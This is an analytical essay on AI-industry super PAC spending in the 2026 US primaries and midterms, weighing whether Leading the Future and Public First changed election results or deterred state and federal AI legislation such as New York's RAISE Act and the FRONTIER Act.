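Texas, North Carolina and Illinois voted in March 2026. In an early tally by Transformer, candidates backed by AI money won in four House districts. The two Texas winners were Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, whose ads had said little about AI. Another Texas race went to a runoff. The only outright loser was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman whom Leading the Future backed in Illinois.

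The Illinois primaries also suggested that tech money could itself become an issue. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto industry spending became a "lightning rod" there. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary, but she won by nearly 8 points. White thought at the time that her win could be an early sign of a backlash, or that the industry might simply have picked a strong opponent.

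Leading the Future claimed victories in all three states. Its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that this success had allowed the group to "expand our footprint." By the summer, CNBC counted 28 candidates with the group's support. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a copy of the article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The safety network's side had won 10 of its 11 races, all but the one in New York's 12th District.

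### Why Leading the Future went after Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, ran for the 12th District seat in Manhattan that Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from. In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to keep Bores out of Congress. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* describes the pledge as payback for his work on the RAISE Act. Leading the Future also promised to oppose candidates elsewhere who "play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI.

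That second promise makes the campaign against Bores a clear case of deterrent spending, because a group that only wanted to keep one assemblyman out of the House would not have needed to make it. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group leader, told Rogelberg the industry's message was that anyone who led a push for AI rules without its input would become a target.

Bores made the fight part of his campaign. He ran on his record as sponsor of one of the first state AI safety laws and tried to draw on voters' hostility to AI, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. City & State (2026) counted eight candidates on the ballot and called the AI industry another main character in the race.

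Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler, won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. Lasher had the support of Democratic leaders and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that before the vote Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the technology companies that backed Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" behind the spending that he would not take his cues from either of them.

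### How much the two sides spent on one primary

Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to $27 million, mainly because they include different groups.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups behind the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | Public First network only |
| Citation Needed's tracker | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | Public First network only |
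| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Credited to Public First |
| Politico | $8 million | More than $18 million | All groups, with about $12 million from Public First |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All groups |

Subtracting $8.1 million from the $21.3 million Sledge reported in The Intercept leaves $13.2 million, which matches the tracker's figure for the safety network. NOTUS also puts that network's spending at roughly $13 million. The higher totals include spending by outside groups, such as Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back. The $15 million Stan attributes to Public First is harder to explain, but may include some money from its allies.

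On any of these counts, more AI money was spent for Bores than against him, and the ratio was more than two to one with all groups included. The contest is therefore a poor test of what an attack can do to a politician who has no allied spending to counter it.

### What each side made of the result

Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but it hardly celebrated his loss. Its election-night statement did not name him. When asked about his defeat, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

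Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which favors regulation, took this silence as an admission: "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Calvin argued that the attack had helped Bores, who was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future became involved. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," because it had shown how much money the safety side could raise. Kovacevich disagreed, saying that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." He told Rogelberg that the safety network had wanted to claim it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation but could not.

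Calvin's argument about the polls is weaker than it sounds. Leading the Future announced its opposition to Bores about seven months before the vote, when many candidates in a crowded primary are still unknown. He could have risen because voters got to know him, because of the $19 million in supportive spending, or because the attack drew attention to him. The attack also prompted some of that supportive spending, so the causes would be hard to separate even with good polling.

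The industry's money may not have been what defeated Bores, because Lasher was the expected winner and had the backing of his party's leaders and a very rich former mayor. But the margin was small enough that $8 million of negative advertising could have made the difference, and neither side can show what would have happened without it.

The industry gained very little from Lasher winning instead of Bores. Lasher supports the law that made Bores a target, and unlike Bores, he wants a moratorium on new data centers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

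The group seems to have changed its methods afterward. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of this kind. Within days it announced $600,000 in support for Jay Feely, a candidate in a competitive Republican primary in Arizona. Public First was more eager to repeat the contest. Carson said "we would welcome another fight like Bores" and named Colorado as a likely place for it.

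### The general election

The rematch was far smaller. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge calculated that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent around $60 million by then, so this would be about $3 million.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. It could have spent much more. As of October 26, it had spent $7.4 million and reported $34 million in cash across its network.

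Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." On this view, the industry stayed out of close races because its help had become a liability. White suggests that super PACs spend money in safe seats to buy or reward loyalty from people who will be in Congress anyway. Both explanations could be true, since a group worried about a backlash has even more reason to help candidates who can't lose.

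The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs in the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent, according to Stan. White's count the day after the vote was nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat and a doctor. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calls this one of the most shocking Senate results of the night.

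Andrews had run ads against "Data Center Darline" that portrayed Graham as more concerned with the president's data center than with the cost of living. The industry's help for Graham may have fitted Andrews's message, but the ads attacked Graham's position on data centers, which Andrews could have done even if no super PAC had been involved.

These are the clearest results for each network and its allies, mostly from White's rundown of the races:

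| Spender | Race and purpose | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | New York 12, against Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost the primary |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate, for Graham | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Graham lost in November |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1, for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost in November |
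| Public First | New York 12, for Bores | $13.2 million | Bores lost the primary |
| Public First | Alabama 2, for Rhett Marques in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| Public First | Colorado 8, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost in November |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate, for Pete Ricketts in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won in November |
| Guardrails Alliance | North Carolina 1, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Buckhout lost in November |
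| You Can Push Back | Colorado 8, for Manny Rutinel in the primary | $977,000 | Rutinel won in November |

The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans in Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Four House races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money were still too close to call on November 4.

Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. At least 59% of the safety network's money went to two candidates who never reached Congress, Bores and Marques. Public First still called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

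A comparison by dollars would therefore favor the industry network, which got the result it wanted in New York and put much of its remaining money into safe seats. It would also count Lasher's victory as a success for a group that promotes AI infrastructure, even though Lasher wants a moratorium on data centers.

### Why a high win rate proves little

Like Fairshake, an AI super PAC can win most of its races by picking favorites. To estimate what its money achieved, we would need to subtract the wins it would have had anyway:

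wins due to spending ≈ actual wins − number of races × average chance of winning without help.

Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries by the summer. If each candidate would have had a 90% chance without the group's help, about 23.4 of them would have been expected to win anyway, so the money could account for one or two wins. If the chance was 95%, the expected number is 24.7, or about as many as actually won. Nobody has published such odds for all 26, but White's analysis suggests that they were high. Across the crypto and AI industries, super PACs spent money in 105 contests where the outcome was never really in doubt and only 44 competitive ones.

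The major networks did not support a single underdog. In Massachusetts, for example, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh, who was 15 to 20 points ahead in his primary. Kovacevich similarly told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who usually win.

Win rates also give a cheap race the same weight as an expensive one. By early July, Public First's candidates had won 91% of their races, but about 63% of its money had gone to the one candidate who lost. White's *Election results* covers the crypto and AI industries' combined spending in primaries for 88 seats on the November ballot. The industries got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but spent only 72% of their money on the winning side.

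In November, the national swing toward Democrats made it even harder to tell what the spending had achieved. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Republicans in close races tended to lose whether or not an AI group had helped them.

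Suppose a network supports six Republicans who each have an even chance in an ordinary year, so it should expect three wins. If the whole country then moves 6 points toward the Democrats, it might get none, even though its ads worked just as well. Such a shift also makes spending against Republicans look more effective than it was. Public First opposed Evans in Colorado and he lost, but so did many Republican incumbents whom no AI group had opposed.

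The same caution applies to claims that voters punished candidates for supporting AI. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters." This would be strong evidence if boosters were much rarer among Republicans who kept their seats. Without that comparison, it may show only that most House Republicans in vulnerable districts were boosters. Republicans overall scored well above Democrats on support for data centers, so Republican losses were bound to remove many of the industry's supporters from Congress.

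Some of the most quoted losses have little to do with AI. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent $112 million on the general election, $74.7 million of it on the losing side. But crypto groups lost $64 million of that, or 86%, in the Ohio Senate race alone. The total therefore mostly reflects crypto's largest bet and provides little evidence about how either AI network performed.

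### How many votes can advertising move?

Since the results can't isolate the effect of the money, experiments are a better guide to what it could have done. In a typical field experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compare their choices with those of similar voters it didn't contact. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero.

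Persuasion can still work in some conditions. Kalla and Broockman found effects when a campaign reached voters long before the election and measured their views at once, but these faded. They also found effects when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding voters who would care. Persuasion had effects in primaries too. In a general election, most voters already know from the party label which candidate they prefer, but primary candidates all have the same label, so an ad may be one of the few things a voter knows about them.

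Their evidence came mostly from mail, phone calls and visits, whereas super PACs rely on advertising. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The ads had small average effects on people's opinions of the candidates and on their votes. The effects were about as small for attack ads as for positive ones, and about as small during the primaries as during the general election, which is evidence against the idea that primaries are always more open to persuasion. But these results may not apply to most House candidates, who are less well known than the 2016 presidential candidates were.

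Ads do seem to matter more when candidates are less well known. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared television advertising with election results from 2000 to 2018 and found that ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. The ads worked mainly by changing voters' minds, not by bringing more supporters to the polls. Luke Hewitt, David Broockman, Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2024) examined 617 ads that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Some ads were clearly more persuasive than others, but common theories about persuasion were of limited use in predicting which. Campaigns that can afford to test many ads and broadcast the best ones widely can therefore get more from each dollar.

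This research suggests that ads have small effects in most general elections and somewhat larger ones in contests between little-known candidates, including many House primaries. Even a small effect can change the result of a close primary. Suppose 100,000 people vote and the leader is 3,000 votes ahead of the runner-up. Each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so 1,500 switchers, or 1.5% of the voters, would produce a tie.

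New York's 12th District was that kind of contest. If the attack ads alone took a point or two from Bores, they may have lost him the seat. But the ads supporting him had more than twice the funding and presumably gained him some votes, so the AI industry's internal fight could easily have left him better off than if both networks had stayed out. The research doesn't settle which happened, because the average effect of an ad is a poor guide to a race in which voters saw so many from both sides.

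The case for a large effect in South Carolina is much weaker. Voters there could see which candidate was the Republican, and the ads had to overcome a national swing. A few million dollars of ads was unlikely to save Graham, so his loss is weak evidence that the same money would be useless in a race that drew less attention. The research also offers a sensible reason for the networks' heavy spending on primaries, apart from any fear of the public's mood.

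### The donors' second thoughts

Some of the people closest to the industry network's funding lost confidence in the spending before November. Greg Brockman decided not to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, which would have doubled his and his wife's contributions. Stan reports that in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Altman was speaking a few weeks before the general election about a network whose candidates had won almost every primary they entered, so he evidently did not judge its success by its win rate. But his remark is a judgment rather than a measurement, and he had other reasons to make it. OpenAI had been distancing itself from Leading the Future since the weeks before the New York primary, and it had begun to support stricter state safety rules and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.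 Reporters kept linking the super PAC to OpenAI, which was awkward for the company whether or not the ads moved votes.

Carson said pressure from his own super PACs had made OpenAI pull away. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the company declined to comment on the group. The White House was also taking more interest in regulating frontier models at the time, which would have given OpenAI a reason to move even without pressure from Public First.

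The safety network's donors have not publicly expressed comparable regret, but the network also did less than it had planned. Carson told CNBC in the summer that it would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but shortly before the general election, Citation Needed's tracker showed spending in 14 races.

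## Did the spending change what lawmakers did?

A super PAC that wins few close races can still get its way if politicians fear it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story from the day before the New York primary, Molly White says that Bores would have had little effect on federal law as a junior member of Congress. White thinks a major focus of the AI groups was "sending a message to other candidates" who might support stricter rules, and that the winning side would use its victories as a threat.

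If the message worked, lawmakers would have dropped bills, weakened them or kept quiet. The order of events helps show where that could have happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | A House committee approves a moratorium on state AI laws |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium |
| August 25, 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs a frontier AI law, SB 53 |
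| November 2025 | Leading the Future targets Bores, and Public First forms |
| December 2025 | Republicans drop preemption from the annual defense bill |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| December 19, 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| Early June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft federal law |
| June 23, 2026 | Bores loses his primary |
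| July 23, 2026 | The draft returns as a bill, the FRONTIER Act |

### Two defeats in Congress

The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws came too early for any AI super PAC to have affected it. NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from a coalition of civil society groups, called its scope "sweeping" while it was still in the House. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that it would have replaced state laws aimed at AI with "essentially nothing." The Senate removed it eight weeks before the super PAC Leading the Future existed, so overriding state laws without federal rules was already unpopular by then.

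The industry's allies tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill. This time Leading the Future took part. Gizmodo reported in November that the network had begun a $10 million campaign for a uniform national approach. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the network's nonprofit ran ads aimed at policymakers that presented national standards as a way to protect children and jobs.

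Republican leaders took preemption out of the defense bill anyway. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, calling it "controversial" and saying both sides were "kind of dug in." The network lost even though it had more than $100 million in commitments, the president's support for its main goal and a Congress that remembered Fairshake.

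This is good evidence that the network could not push preemption through Congress in 2025, but weaker evidence about whether the threat of spending deters lawmakers. No AI super PAC had yet spent money in an election, so lawmakers could only guess how much damage one might do. Leading the Future had also threatened politicians who wrote AI rules, not everyone who declined to put preemption in a defense bill.

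### The president's order

Trump's executive order gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* counts the order and permission for Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China as major wins for the industry, and notes that technology leaders had showered Trump with money, flattery and grand gestures.

Fear of a super PAC is unlikely to have caused the order. Trump is in his second term and faces no further election, and he was already calling for a single federal standard. Gizmodo reports that the White House disliked Leading the Future's willingness to help Democrats. But several of the network's donors are also major donors to Trump, so they may have influenced the order in another way.

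The order also makes it harder to tell what influenced state legislators, because from December 2025 they faced pressure from the White House as well as the industry. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, to drop his AI transparency bill, which Axios describes as an early target of the administration's campaign against state AI laws. A Republican legislator who gave in to such a request might have feared the president, the super PACs or both.

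### How New York's law got weaker

The RAISE Act offers the best support for the view that the threat worked, because a strong bill became a weaker law while the super PAC was attacking its author. The legislature passed the bill by large margins in June 2025, before Leading the Future launched. But New York governors can negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors after it passes, and Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act.

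Leading the Future ran its first ad against Bores in December, amid rumors that Hochul might weaken the RAISE Act. The ad said the bill would "CRUSH innovation" and cost New York jobs. Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the bill with the text of California's SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors then won some provisions back.

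| Provision | Legislature's bill | Hochul's opening proposal | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What a company must report | Actual, suspected or imminent incidents | Actual incidents | Actual or suspected incidents |
| How the law decides which companies it covers | Cost of computing | Revenue | Revenue |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban, but a warning in the safety plan |

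The sponsors' largest loss was probably the ban on releasing unsafe models. Basing coverage on revenue rather than computing cost also matters, because a start-up can spend billions of investors' dollars on a powerful model before it earns much. Hochul signed the act on December 19 on the understanding that legislators would pass the agreed changes in 2026. Fines in the agreed version reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

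The super PAC could have contributed by making Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, wary of becoming its next target. But ordinary lobbying can also explain the changes. Axios reports that technology lobbyists negotiated them by arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, thanked Hochul for aligning the two states' laws. Hochul explained the changes in her approval message by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

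California's legislators also made significant changes to SB 53 at the request of AI developers, and they made most of them before or just after Leading the Future launched. If lobbying was enough to weaken that bill, it could also explain how the industry weakened a similar bill in another state a few months later, even without a super PAC.

The sponsors' behavior doesn't suggest fear either. Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes bargained for stricter terms after the attack began. Bores had little to lose by then, since he was already a target and was using the attack in his campaign. Gounardes is the more informative example. He boasted to City & State New York that the sponsors had "fought back" against technology investors and passed the strongest law in the country.

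The states that Leading the Future chose to work in first also provide some evidence. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning (2026)* lists these as California, Illinois, Ohio and New York, where legislators were already writing AI bills. California and New York enacted frontier safety laws within four months of the network's launch, and the Illinois legislature passed one in 2026. The network picked these states because they were close to acting, so they don't show what happened to bills at an earlier stage. But they rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the threat stopped legislators from regulating AI at all.

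### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

By June 2026 the debate in Congress had moved from whether to block state laws to what states should get in return. The Obernolte–Trahan draft paired its three-year override of state laws on AI development with independent audits of the largest developers. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that makes large AI companies mark generated images, audio and video.

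Trahan, a Democrat who favored more oversight, accepted preemption, and Obernolte moved at least as far in the other direction. LawAI notes that he had supported the 2025 moratorium and was now endorsing substantial federal oversight. An exchange of concessions explains both moves, while a threat from the industry's super PACs could explain only Trahan's.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft on the day of its release, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The labor federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and the AI-safeguards advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) all opposed its preemption of state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but planned to look to Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and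 Commerce Committee, rather than to Obernolte for AI legislation. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Support from the industry network did not lead Democrats to a common position. In April, Leading the Future had endorsed several House Democrats, including Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and The Tech Oversight Project complained about the endorsements in its *COALITION LETTER* (2026). Gottheimer helped lead the commission that rejected the draft, while Subramanyam later sponsored the revised bill. Public First Action had also run ads praising Gottheimer, so he may have felt free to disappoint either side. Two lawmakers are too few to establish a pattern, and Leading the Future may itself have had doubts about a bill with mandatory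 audits.

The bill's sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed its preemption of state laws, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, still required independent audits, along with published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

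Bores lost his primary in the middle of those seven weeks. If his defeat had frightened the sponsors, they would have had reason to move toward the industry's position, but they gave the states more room and kept the audits. This suggests that the objections to their first draft mattered more to them than his loss. The loss may still have had some effect, since the sponsors needed Democratic votes and had to answer those objections regardless.

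The technology and the politics around it had also changed. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills as concern grew about powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable. He credited the models rather than his own network, though claiming credit would have benefited him. Politico reported that the White House was taking more interest in frontier models, which also made it safer for Republicans to favor rules.

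### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. LegiScan's record of the FRONTIER Act shows no action after the House referred it to two committees in July. In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

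Each side can like something about the stalemate, since developers face no general federal safety law and the states keep their power to regulate. Lawmakers' fear of the spending could be part of the reason for the delay, but Congress was also stalled on most other subjects. Adam Kovacevich told NPR in June that people were putting little energy into writing federal standards before the midterms.

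The elections have changed who will write the next bill. Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do," but Republicans lose control of the House in January. Ted Lieu, who helps lead the Democrats' commission, told Roll Call that the commission would have a framework ready for a Democratic majority by the end of 2026. He also told CNBC that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that sets a minimum federal standard, so the party may accept some forms of preemption.

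It is therefore too early to compare the AI network's record with Fairshake's. Crypto's stablecoin law came from the Congress elected in 2024, and the candidates the AI networks helped to elect cannot vote in the new Congress until it begins in January 2027. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, predicted in The Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI groups' efforts in both parties "will certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress.

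Lobbying will make it hard to isolate any effect of super PAC spending on lawmakers. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an Issue One count in the NPR story. Leading the Future's main super PAC reported raising almost as much that year but spent very little of it before 2026.

### What politicians said about the threat

The campaign against Bores frightened some legislators. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House who was running for the state Senate, belongs to a group of about 20 legislators across the country who work on technology and keep in regular contact. "It's terrifying," she said of the campaign. "We're all pretty nervous." This is the most direct evidence that the message reached people outside New York. But Priestley also said the pressure had made the group's members want to help one another, and she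 did not say anyone had dropped a bill.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, which favors regulation, thought the first ad against Bores attacked the RAISE Act so that other legislators would know what Bores had done to provoke the industry. The second ad attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company with an immigration enforcement contract, in Billen's view to show them how much an attack could hurt. Bores said he never worked on that contract and quit because he objected to it.

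Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future described a milder purpose, saying the first ad was meant to present Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan coalition that recognized AI's promise. The two accounts are compatible, because a politician who fears looking like an outlier has a reason to avoid Bores's position.

Fiefia criticized AI super PAC money in his campaign for the Utah Senate, won his race in June and said he would keep working on AI. In New York, Lasher campaigned on AI safety even though he could see how Bores's record had hurt Bores. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel ran for Congress in favor of AI regulation.

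These candidates show that the threat did not silence everyone, but they don't show that it backfired. Fiefia had written an AI bill and Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before the primary campaign reached its height, so neither was new to the issue. A backlash would be easier to establish if politicians with no record on AI had taken up the issue and said the attack on Bores was why.

Bores gave two accounts of what his defeat would mean. Writing in The Nation (2026) a week before the primary, he warned that if he lost, a "chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. In his concession speech, he said the industry had wanted people to be afraid and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back" (WYSU 2026). Neither statement is good evidence of what lawmakers did, because he needed supporters to see the stakes before the vote and other politicians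 not to lose heart after it.

Bores had a better argument for why AI might differ from crypto. "People don't really think about crypto unless they are in the industry," he said. "Everybody is thinking about AI." Lawmakers gain more from taking a popular position on an issue when voters care about it, so it takes a larger threat to keep them quiet.

Other groups also used deterrence, warning politicians that they would lose support if they accepted the industry's help. The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked the Democrats Leading the Future had endorsed to disavow its support. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to pledge to reject the network, and lists Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement among the more than 50 groups in its coalition.

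There is no well-documented case of a lawmaker who dropped an AI bill out of fear of Leading the Future. This is weak evidence that none did, because a legislator who gives in has good reason to hide it. Reporters can easily find a legislator like Fiefia, who wants voters to know that he stood up to the industry, but one who quietly decided not to write a bill leaves no bill, press release or vote to find. It is similarly hard to show that Public First gave lawmakers courage, since those who already planned to speak up would also welcome its help.

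### How to tell deterrence from coincidence

Researchers could look for the missing bills by comparing lawmakers who had more to fear from a super PAC with those who had less, before and after August 2025. The estimate would be

effect of the threat = change among exposed lawmakers − change among safe lawmakers.

Suppose they count the share of state legislators who sponsor a frontier AI safety bill in a year. The figures here are invented.

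| Legislators | Year before the launch | Year after the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to an attack | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Safe from an attack | 24% | 36% | +12 points |

Sponsorship rose in both groups, but by 9 percentage points less among exposed legislators. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the threat kept about 9 in every 100 exposed legislators from sponsoring a bill. The growth in AI bills that Carson described therefore does not show that the threat failed.

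It is hard to decide which legislators were exposed to the spending. A narrow win in November is a poor measure of exposure because the AI networks spent most of their money in primaries. It is better to count legislators who face a serious primary challenge or plan to run for Congress, as Bores did. Retiring legislators would be a natural comparison group, although they may also be less inclined to start ambitious bills.

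The two groups might also have diverged for other reasons. Legislators in close primaries may hear more from voters angry about data centers, which would push them toward regulation and hide some of the spending's deterrent effect. Researchers could check whether the groups had moved together in the years before the launch. They could also run the same comparison on bills to protect children online, which both AI networks say they favor. If exposed legislators held back on frontier AI but not on child safety, fear of the industry network would be a more convincing explanation than general caution.

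Trump's order put more pressure on Republicans, so researchers should compare legislators within the same party. Public First is harder to control for because it formed less than three months after Leading the Future, when many state legislatures were out of session. Most of the later data would therefore show the combined effect of Leading the Future's threat and Public First's promised protection.

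An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could survey state legislators in confidence, remind half of them, chosen at random, about the $8 million spent against Bores, and then ask all of them which AI bills they would sponsor. A difference between the two groups would show that the reminder affected their answers, though the effect would look smaller if some legislators already had the spending in mind. Dated drafts and staff emails could help show whether anyone had shelved a real bill because of the spending.

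## Does political money show how strongly people care?

Lawmakers who give way to a super PAC might defend themselves by saying they are listening to people who care a great deal. Hill's model gives this defense some support, because in it candidates learn how strongly voters feel by watching what voters give up, including the money they donate. If a $25 million gift shows strength of feeling in the same way as an evening spent at a council meeting, then a super PAC's budget measures intensity, and politicians have a respectable reason to consider it.

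### What a gift can tell a candidate

A donation costs the giver money, whereas telling a pollster that AI policy is "very important" is free. Donating also lets people take part when they have no time to volunteer. A parent who can't attend a weeknight council meeting may still be able to give $50.

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 case that upheld limits on gifts to candidates, the Supreme Court wrote that the size of a gift is at most "a very rough index of the intensity" of the giver's support. In a footnote, it added that the giver's financial ability and past giving matter too. *One Man, One Dollar* (Vanberg 2005) quotes a later passage in which the Court expected a candidate's funds to vary with the "size and intensity" of the candidate's support. But the Court was assuming a cap on each gift. When the cap was $1,000, a candidate needed at least 1,000 donors to raise $1 million, whereas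 a super PAC can raise that much from one donor.

Some legal scholars, including David Strauss (1994) by Vanberg's account, defend caps for this reason. They compare fundraising to a "money primary," an early vote among donors, in which a cap works like a rule of one person, one vote. In *Political Money and Freedom of Speech* (1997), Kathleen Sullivan of Stanford Law School opposed limits even on gifts to candidates. The law professor Frank Askin set out her arguments in order to dispute them, in a reply of the same title. According to Askin, Sullivan held that the ability to raise money is "to some extent" a sign of popularity. She also saw nothing wrong with interest groups pursuing their ends by lobbying and mobilizing voters, and asked why using money should be more suspect.

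Askin answered partly from his experience as a Democratic candidate for Congress in 1986. He raised about $165,000 in small gifts, and his opponent, with much help from the real estate industry, outspent him 4.5 to one. Askin thinks he probably had more individual donors. Even his keenest supporters among the larger funders refused to give until he could show where he would find half a million dollars. One losing candidate's account is weak evidence, but it illustrates how donors can consider a candidate's chances as well as how much they like the candidate. The AI networks mostly backed favorites, so they seem to have considered chances too. The amount they spent on a candidate is therefore a poor guide to how much they wanted that candidate to win.

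The case for caps assumes, in part, that candidates who rely on large gifts tend to have unpopular traits that their ads don't reveal. If so, they should do worse with voters, but Vanberg found no evidence of this in House elections from 1990 to 2002. His result gives Sullivan's side some support, but a person could then give a House candidate at most $1,000 per election, so we can't infer much from it about gifts of $25 million.

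### What $25 million costs a billionaire

Suppose a donor with $2 billion gives $25 million, or 1.25% of that fortune. Someone with $50,000 in savings who gave the same share would give $625. The first gift is 40,000 times as large, but it is arguably no greater a sacrifice.

Comparing shares makes sense if each extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. Economists often represent this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. A person with wealth W who gives away an amount g then loses

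ln W − ln(W − g) ≈ g ÷ W,

so equal shares hurt about equally. The assumption may flatter the rich, because someone with $50,000 may need the money for rent or a medical bill.

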